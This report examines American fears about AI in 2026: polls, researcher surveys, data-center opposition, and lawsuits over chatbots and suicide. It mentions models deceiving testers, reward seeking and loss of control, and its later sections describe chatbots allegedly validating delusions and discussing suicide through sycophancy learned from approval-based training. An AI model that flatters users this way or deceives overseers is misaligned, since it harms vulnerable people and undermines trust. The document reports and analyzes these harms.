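ABC News reports that 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Fewer saw a high risk of greater economic inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%).

*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans, recruited online, rated 16 concerns. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Jobs came fourth, and gradually handing control to AI systems came seventh. The scores below the top three were so close that their exact order means little.

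The options listed in a survey can also make a fear look more or less important than it is. In the British survey, the public's top three harms were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was worse customer service, which most American pollsters would probably not think to include.

Jobs stand out more when people describe their worries in their own words. McClain and Park note that job loss was one of the top reasons Americans gave for their concern about AI in 2021. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) summarizes an analysis of Quora and Reddit discussions that found worries about employment and about AI in healthcare. But the paper also describes a 2023 survey of 122 Germans, who thought threats to their careers were unlikely and considered cybersecurity the most critical risk.

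Where loss of control ranks among the public's fears depends most on how the question is worded. Extinction came last in ABC News' figures, but Labow reports that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. These answers are compatible, because someone can think extinction is unlikely, be uneasy that it is possible, and want people to stay in charge.

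Americans rarely mention AI when pollsters ask about the country's problems in general. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks them to name the most important one in their own words, and only about 1% mention computers or technology. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reports a July survey of what voters wanted candidates to talk about. It lists immigration at 7% and healthcare at 5%, but AI was not among the common topics. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters' priorities shortly before the election were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

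Opposition to AI is therefore widespread, but few people name AI as their top concern. Some of those who answer "the economy" may be thinking of AI's effect on their jobs. A low ranking doesn't rule out new laws. Americans didn't list ozone depletion among their environmental worries in the early 1980s, yet the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987.

### What researchers fear

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published papers on AI in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 4.0% named alignment and control, and 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. When the researchers chose from a list of harms, their top three were the same as the British public's.

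O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology". The answers don't fully support this, because asking researchers for their greatest worry doesn't show what else worries them. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher could put the probability at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

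Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey, later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. She is right that this is worth asking, and the answers are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously. But the answers are guesses, so they are poor evidence of how large the danger is.

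In the 2024 survey, researchers who work for companies were slightly more likely than the rest to name jobs (9% to 7%), and almost none of them named the environment. More of them also thought the public worries too much about AI. A Pew survey of more than 1,000 American AI experts that year found them much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy, although both groups wanted more regulation.

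People who specialize in AI risk are more alarmed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their ratings. They estimated that, without new safeguards, dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and self-copying had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and misalignment about a 17% chance.

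These numbers are less apocalyptic than they sound, because the panel's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single very bad hurricane can cause. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When they picked the three risks that concerned them most, the leading choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

Good data on alignment specialists is scarce because the field is small and surveys of it tend to rely on volunteers, so the failure modes they study are the best guide to what they fear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made experts more concerned, or experts who were already concerned may have been more likely to study the arguments.

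The table compares these results. The second column gives each fear's rank among ABC News' five risks, and the third gives its rank among the 16 in the online study. The fourth shows how many AI researchers named it their greatest worry in 2024. Unless marked otherwise, the fifth gives the risk panel's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. A dash means there is too little data for a figure.

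| Fear | US poll, 2026 | US online study, 2025 | AI researchers | Risk panel | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, scams and other malicious use | 1st of 5 | 2nd of 16 (scams) | 10.6% | 21% | Misuse |
| False information | — | 1st | 8.8% | 13% | Misuse, or a model's own errors |
| Job loss | 2nd | 4th | 7.1% | 11% even with new safeguards (with inequality) | Social effect |
| Loss of human skills and judgment | 3rd | — | 2.3% | — | Social effect |
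| Inequality and concentrated power | 4th (inequality) | 5th (power) | 3.9% (power) | 18% | Social effect |
| Loss of control | 5th (extinction) | 7th | 4.0% | 17% (misalignment) | Alignment failure |
| Privacy | — | — | 4.0% | — | Misuse |
| Electricity and water | — | — | 1.4% (energy) | 12% even with new safeguards (environment) | Social effect |
| Harm to children | — | — | — | — | Varies; includes sycophancy |

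The items in different columns do not match exactly. For example, the poll question about hacking covers attacks by criminals and attacks by AI systems that have escaped control. Privacy has no American rank here, though it was among the top three harms in Britain. Electricity and water are the top reasons people give for opposing data centers, but that does not show how they compare with other fears about AI.

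The public's fears resemble those of ordinary AI researchers much more than those of alignment specialists. Both the public and ordinary researchers worry mainly about what people will do with AI and what it will do to society. Because experts differ in what they fear, appealing to them cannot settle whether the public's fears are misplaced.

The comparison is also a weak test of whether the public's fear is out of proportion. A third of Americans see a "high risk" of extinction, while the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. Many people would call a 5% chance of extinction high, just as they would a 5% chance that their flight would crash.

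### Whether knowledge changes people's fears

If unfamiliarity caused the gap, people who know more about AI or use it more should have fears closer to the specialists', but there is little sign of this. In the online study, participants' ratings of their own knowledge did not predict their overall level of concern. However, only 10 of the 403 participants called themselves experts, so the study provides little evidence about people who know a great deal.

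Poll results conflict on whether more educated people worry more about AI. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans. Half of the college graduates regularly used AI tools, and graduates were also the most worried about losing jobs to AI. But in AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll*, a pollster says less educated people were more concerned. Both are brief secondhand accounts, and the pollsters may have asked about different things.

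Using AI may strengthen fears about work more than fears about control, because users can watch a chatbot write a good report in a minute, but few ever see a test of whether it would deceive people. Among AI researchers, beliefs about the future seem to matter more than familiarity with AI. Of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others.

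### Trust in AI companies

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and only 3% said they had a lot. The 74% includes 45% who had no trust at all.

They do not have much faith in politicians either. In Labow's figures, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, more than chose either party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two parties' supporters had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats have since become far more negative.

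Some researchers share this distrust. A majority of researchers surveyed in 2024 thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition discourages companies from being careful, because a company that slows down for safety bears all the disadvantages while everyone shares the benefit.

European shoppers who distrusted regulators were wrong about the danger of eating genetically modified food, but many of their complaints about the regulators were sound. Distrust of AI companies could have better results, because it leads people to support a remedy that alignment researchers also have reason to want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Outside testers could look for deception and reward seeking even if the voters who supported testing had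 never heard of these problems.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Job loss is among the public's biggest fears about AI, though it is not an alignment failure. Americans also feared losing their jobs to machines in the early 1960s. Unemployment reached about 7% in 1961, as companies were installing computers and automatic machinery. In 1962 President Kennedy said that keeping everyone employed while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade. In 1964 a group of economists, scientists and activists warned President Johnson that machines would soon produce almost everything with little human labor, and they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

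Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its members included the head of IBM, the president of the auto workers' union and the economist Robert Solow. They reported in early 1966 that technology was eliminating jobs but not work, and that the main cause of high unemployment was weak demand.

Suppose each worker produces 3% more every year. If customers also buy 3% more, companies need no additional workers, and unemployment rises as young people leave school and look for jobs. If customers buy 5% more, companies need about 2% more workers. By the time the commission reported, tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand, and unemployment had fallen below 4%.

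The fear of mass unemployment was exaggerated, but some workers were harmed. More than half of American coal-mining jobs disappeared during the 1950s, partly because of new machines, and a miner in West Virginia could not easily become a computer programmer in New York. The commission recommended a minimum income, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and two years of free education after high school. Congress had begun paying to retrain workers in 1962, but it never adopted the minimum income, and public interest faded as jobs became plentiful.

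The commission's reasoning may not apply to AI. When machines took over digging coal, people could move to jobs that machines could not do. If AI can also do the new jobs, higher demand will create work for AI systems instead of for people. One researcher in the 2024 survey wrote that "this is the first time that AI may replace white collar jobs entirely". The experience of the 1960s is a reason to doubt predictions that mass unemployment is imminent, but it does not show what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

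### Jobs in 2026

McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Far fewer fear for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

Economists disagreed in 2026 about whether AI had started to eliminate jobs. McClain and Park cite some who warned that AI threatened jobs and others who thought it was creating them. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, was in the second group. In June he saw no evidence that AI was killing jobs.

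Employment figures are hard to interpret. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting poor sales. Another may use AI instead of hiring ten graduates, and no job losses will appear in the statistics. Most people in the Pew survey were also making a prediction about the next 20 years, so a healthy job market in 2026 does not prove them wrong. It is too early to say whether the concern is out of proportion.

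### Losing work and losing power

Some people who write about AI risk think mass unemployment could itself lead to a loss of control. In Saeri and colleagues' summary of the argument, governments and companies now need human labor, thinking and consent, which gives ordinary people some power over them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and officials can refuse to carry out an order. If AI systems did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing, and a government that collected most of its taxes from a few AI companies would have less reason to please anyone else. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

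Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, thinks that many people sense this danger without having a name for it. In a survey of about 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. The poll cannot show that opposition to a world without work and support for human decision-making have the same cause, since people may also value work for its pay, company or sense of purpose.

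A good objection to the argument is that retired people do not work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in most democracies because they vote. If elections remained fair, people without jobs could vote for a share of what AI produced. But retired people live under institutions that still depend on workers, such as the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse to help cancel an election. Nobody knows how well voting rights would survive if AI systems did those jobs too.

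If the argument is right, the public's fear about jobs is closer to the researchers' fear of losing control than the table suggests, even though every AI system might be doing what its owner wanted. The usual remedies would solve only part of the problem. A monthly government payment could replace lost wages, but if a later government cut the payment, the people who depended on it could not resist by going on strike.

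## The fight against data centers

Data centers are buildings full of computers, and AI companies need very large ones to train and run their models. In 2026 they became the target of the largest organized part of the American backlash against AI. Opponents complain mostly about water, electricity bills, pollution and noise, and rarely about models that deceive their testers or escape control. But training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so people who object to a data center's water use might slow risky AI development without meaning to.

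### The fall in support

In January 2026, 37% of Americans supported building a data center within three miles of their home and 28% opposed it, according to POLITICO polling cited in *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026). By July, 24% supported it and 41% opposed it. In October, POLITICO found that half opposed it.

Other polls found more opposition, partly because they worded the question differently. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a March Gallup survey in which 71% opposed a local data center. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. ABC News reports that about two-thirds oppose new data centers anywhere in the country, so people are not only objecting to having them nearby.

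Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people oppose data centers because they dislike AI. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy AI users were much less gloomy about AI than nonusers, but 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers.

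Opposition is broad. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 70% of adults under 30 were opposed. Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026) found the centers about as unpopular in cities as in the countryside. Local groups do most of the organizing, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted active groups in 49 states. National environmental organizations such as Greenpeace have joined them.

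In April Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution or noise. Only a minority were worried about AI itself. When another poll offered six possible worries, 37% chose higher electricity costs and 21% chose strain on the grid, according to Issues & Insights (2026).

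### Canceled projects and moratoria

Local opposition stopped six American data center projects in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, counts 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects were worth an estimated $64 billion. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of projects canceled that year above $260 billion as of early October.

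These sums probably exaggerate what the opponents have achieved. Developers often propose one project in several places and build it in only one, and some proposals would have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity. Some counts also combine canceled projects with delayed ones. Data Center Watch found 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives its second-quarter count as 45 projects worth $68 billion, so the disruption has not grown every quarter.

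Residents can also lose. In Saline, Michigan, they voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began a few weeks later, according to a May article in Fortune (2026). In Independence, Missouri, the city council approved a project by five votes to four. Two of the five members who voted for it faced primaries that year and lost, and 68% of voters then chose to remove a third member in a recall election.

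More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). New York became the first state with a moratorium, which stops new projects for a year. Texas began a mandatory audit of data centers connected to its grid, and Nebraska limited tax breaks for data centers. Restrictions are less common abroad, but *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) mentions pauses in Thailand and in the Canadian city of Hamilton.

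### The ballot measures of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. Opponents of data centers won all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Urbana and several other towns banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 homes use. Illinois had seven measures, some of which were only advisory. A community in Wisconsin now requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

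Mahoney (2026) says in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted planned projects. This overstates the results, because advisory votes are not binding and the Wisconsin measure only adds a step. But Mahoney reports that 77% of voters sided against the data centers and that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. Towns where people collect enough signatures for a vote are likely to be more hostile to data centers than average, so the opinion polls are a better guide to the whole country.

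### Water

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. When the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked opponents to explain their views, "water" was among the words they used most often. Protesters carry posters with statistics about how much water chatbots use.

Data centers' water use looks less alarming when compared with other uses. Google reported that its data centers worldwide used about 7.7 billion gallons in 2024 (Mills, 2026, *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers*), or about 21 million gallons a day. The average American uses about 82 gallons a day at home, so Google's data centers used about as much as 256,000 people use at home, slightly fewer people than live in Buffalo, New York. American farms use about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation, so they use Google's annual total in a little over an hour and a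 half.

This comparison slightly understates Google's effect on water supplies. Most household water returns to rivers through the sewers, while water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost to the local supply. The power plants that supply data centers also use water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center, estimated that American data centers of all kinds used about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them used another 211 billion. American golf courses use more than twice that total.

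AI's share is growing quickly. Another May article in Fortune (2026) quotes a projection that by 2030 AI could need as much water as 6 to 10 million Americans use at home. Even the higher figure would be about 0.25% of the water the country takes from its rivers, lakes and wells.

A single question to a chatbot uses very little water. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.26 milliliters, about five drops. At that rate, a 17-gallon shower uses as much water as 250,000 prompts. The estimate leaves out water used at power plants, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more than a single prompt. Even so, a person would save more water by taking one shorter shower than by giving up chatbots.

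National averages matter less in a dry town, though. Mills notes that a significant share of Google's water came from areas with medium or high scarcity. In The Dalles, a small city in the dry part of Oregon, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. The city had gone to court to keep a newspaper from getting the figures. Residents who learn about a large new user this way have reason to distrust later assurances, as European shoppers did after mad cow disease.

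Companies can reduce water use by cooling with air or with water that circulates in sealed pipes. These methods usually need more electricity, so a town that limits water use may increase power use, which people also complain about.

### Electricity bills

Data centers used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018, and Fortune says the share could reach 12% by 2028. Whether this raises other people's bills depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has and how regulators divide the costs.

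The clearest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. When expected demand rises faster than supply, the price goes up for everyone. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated three of these auctions without the demand from data centers, including some not yet built, and attributed $23.1 billion to that demand, almost half the total cost. Spread evenly over three years, that is about $115 a year for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

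Growing demand can also lower prices. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, because poles and wires cost about the same however much power they carry. If a grid has room to spare, a large new customer helps cover that cost. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Most of the AI boom came after that period, and the pattern may not hold now that spare capacity is running out.

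Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, illustrates both possibilities. The legislature's research staff concluded in 2024 that the centers were paying their fair share of electricity costs at the time, but estimated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill from the state's largest utility by 2040.

According to studies cited in a June 2026 Fortune article, data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs nationwide by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. If wholesale power makes up 40% of a household's bill, the bill would rise by about 2% to 12%. The complaint about electricity costs has the best evidence behind it, at least in regions like PJM where supply is tight.

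### Gas turbines in Memphis

The best-documented pollution dispute is over the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The company wanted more power than the grid could supply at first, so it brought in as many as 35 gas turbines and ran them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the site is near mostly Black neighborhoods that already had a lot of industrial pollution. Mahoney traces much of today's national movement to the local groups that fought the project.

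In April 2025 an environmental law group published thermal images that appeared to show 33 turbines running. The county issued a permit for 15 of them that July. Air tests for the city found no dangerous levels of ten pollutants, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog, so it is hard to say how much harm the turbines did. Residents could still object that a company had installed a power plant next to them before anybody had approved it.

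xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, then put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where neighbors complained of constant noise. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that the company recently added more of them despite a lawsuit.

Most data centers take their power from the grid and run generators mainly in emergencies, so Memphis is not typical, but it could become more so. In March 2026 President Trump announced voluntary agreements in which technology companies promised to build power plants or otherwise supply their own electricity. That may protect other customers from higher bills, but a gas plant built at a data center would expose its neighbors to exhaust.

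### An accidental brake on AI development

None of these complaints is about an alignment failure. Whether a model deceives its testers doesn't depend on how much water its data center uses or where its electricity comes from.

Even so, people who fear losing control of AI might be glad that opponents of data centers are winning. Training a frontier model occupies many chips for months, and companies also need chips for the experiments that lead to the next model. If fewer data centers open, researchers may have more time to find problems such as reward seeking before models become more capable. Investors are taking a possible slowdown seriously. Axios quotes analysts at Morgan Stanley who see public pushback becoming "a binding constraint" on construction.

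Opposition has probably caused only a short delay so far. *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest more than $690 billion in 2026, and *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that the capacity added in 2025 was a record. If companies have 10 gigawatts of AI data centers and plan to double that in a year, stopping a tenth of the new construction would leave them with 19 gigawatts at the end of the year instead of 20. At the same rate of growth, they would reach 20 about four weeks late. Stopping 30% would delay them by about twelve weeks.

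Even these delays depend on nobody building a replacement somewhere else. A developer turned away by one Ohio town can try the next county, or Texas, or the Persian Gulf. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the strength of the opposition a "uniquely American phenomenon at the moment", so companies may find it fairly easy to build abroad. American officials would have less power to inspect or shut down data centers there. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats now want, would stop developers from moving elsewhere in the country but make foreign sites more attractive.

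If opposition to data centers caused a shortage of computing power, prices would rise, and the richest laboratories could outbid universities, small companies and independent safety researchers. A laboratory could also take computers away from its customers, or from its own safety team, to keep a training run on schedule. The opposition might then delay research on AI failures more than it delayed the development of new models.

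Companies can often settle local complaints. In October Trump encouraged developers to pay a "dividend" to the communities where they build. When the University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, the median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, or 1.5% of the $16 billion project in Saline. A company that paid this, recycled its water and covered its share of the grid would have dealt with most of what the neighbors objected to, and could still train the same model.

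I think the accidental brake is therefore real but weak.

The case for fighting data centers would be stronger if permits depended on what the computers inside are used for. Large data centers are hard to hide, so a state could require their owners to report very large training runs and let outsiders test the resulting models. But a town's zoning board usually has nobody who could judge such tests, and its permits cover things like noise and distance to the nearest house.

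### Local harms and regional prices

The harms behind the opposition are real but vary widely from place to place. Higher power costs in the PJM region are well documented, as is the strain on water supplies in a few dry towns. Opposing the turbines in Memphis was reasonable even without proof that they had made anyone ill.

Concern about water is out of proportion nationally, since golf courses use far more and few people campaign against them. Concern about bills is better supported by the evidence. A town can also reasonably refuse a data center that would do only modest harm, because the building will employ few people once construction ends and most of its benefits go to users elsewhere. The comparison with nuclear plants shows how strongly people object to having a data center nearby, but not how dangerous they think it would be.

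A local ban addresses local harms by keeping the turbines and cooling towers out of town. It does much less about electricity prices, since a data center in the next county draws on the same grid. Ohio has a rule better suited to controlling prices. Since 2025, new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This makes other customers less likely to pay for power lines that a data center asked for and never used.

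The same bans are a badly misdirected defense against alignment failures, though few of the people voting for them intended them as one. Luccioni and LaCroix would object to judging the movement by that standard. They think talk of catastrophic AI is a moral panic that distracts people from harms such as strained grids and water supplies, and that company leaders encourage it because it makes their products seem powerful. A company can profit from warnings about its own product, but that doesn't make the warnings false.

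It is too early to know whether the rules will last or work. New York's moratorium is due to run for only a year, and the November bans are a month old. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that officials are using such pauses to write longer-term rules on land use, infrastructure, water and electricity.

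## Chatbots, suicide and delusion

Unlike most people who fight data centers, the families suing chatbot companies object mainly to how AI models behave. They say that chatbots encouraged their relatives to kill themselves or reinforced their delusions, often by agreeing with whatever a troubled person typed. No court has yet found a company liable for such a death, and nobody knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. But much of what the families describe is sycophancy, which alignment researchers were studying before any of these cases reached court.

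### Garcia, Raine and the state lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in October 2024. She alleged that the app was defective and had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants, who included Google, argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, according to the Free Speech Center.

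Conway was deciding whether the claims deserved a hearing, not whether they were true. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, notes that Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. It is hard to say whether sycophancy counts as a defect or as expression, because it comes from how a company builds its model but users encounter it only as words.

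The case ended without an answer because Garcia settled, on terms that are not in the court record, and dropped the suit for good in October 2026. Three other suits by families against the company ended the same way that month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company had also sought protection from its creditors.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the chats could be accurate, since a model can recommend a helpline in one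 message and write something harmful in another.

A California judge joined the Raine case with 11 others in February 2026. In a memorandum published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers list "heightened sycophancy" among ChatGPT's design defects. In one of the 12 cases, the estate of Suzanne Adams is suing over her murder by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an allegation in a related federal suit that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The California cases are still at an early stage. In August the judge was approving a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

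Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent. They also complain about bad tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court has ruled on the states' claims.

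### A million users a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its users show signs of serious distress. The table applies the shares from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) to the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The last two columns show how often two versions of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in deliberately difficult test conversations.

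| Possible sign in a user's chats | Share of weekly users | Users per week | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The groups overlap, so we cannot add them together. The counts are also uncertain, because OpenAI's software has to find rare cases among hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million show real signs of psychosis. If the software finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or 999 people, more than half of its flags will be false alarms. It may also miss real cases.

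Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. People who are already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. To find out whether chatbots cause distress, we need to know how common distress would be without them.

A federal survey found that about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If each had been planning for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would have been planning suicide in any given week. If they had been planning for five or six weeks on average, the weekly share would have been about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the real average, ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many people would never tell a chatbot about a plan. But OpenAI's figure is not obviously higher than we should expect from a cross-section of the public.

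The same reasoning applies to deaths. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many would leave behind conversations with ChatGPT, some of them disturbing. If chatbots raised or lowered the suicide rate by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year. We could not tell from lawsuits which was happening, because prevented deaths do not lead to lawsuits.

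### Clinical evidence

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for signs of harm from chatbots. In a 2026 paper, they reported 38 patients whose chatbot use might have made them worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so there were probably more such cases. The notes also described patients who seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot to understand their illness. The records cannot show what would have happened to the 38 without a chatbot, but they suggest that harm is not limited to cases that lead to lawsuits.

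The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide therapy. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among the users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, much more than in the waiting group. However, clinicians had helped design Therabot and staff monitored its messages, so the trial doesn't show that general-purpose chatbots help people.

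Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied ordinary use of ChatGPT in a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Luccioni and LaCroix, who regard much of the alarm about AI as a moral panic, cite research finding that early anxieties about AI companions are often exaggerated. Those anxieties are that chatbots will isolate people and replace human relationships, which are much more common problems than psychosis or suicide.

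Trials of this size cannot show whether chatbots cause rare but severe harm. If ChatGPT triggered psychosis in one user in 10,000 each year, an experiment with 981 people would almost certainly miss it, but there would be 80,000 cases a year among 800 million users.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

We know much more about why chatbots flatter people than about how many people they harm. Developers commonly have a model write several answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, which trains the chatbot to agree with its users.

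Anthropic's paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed comparisons of this kind and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

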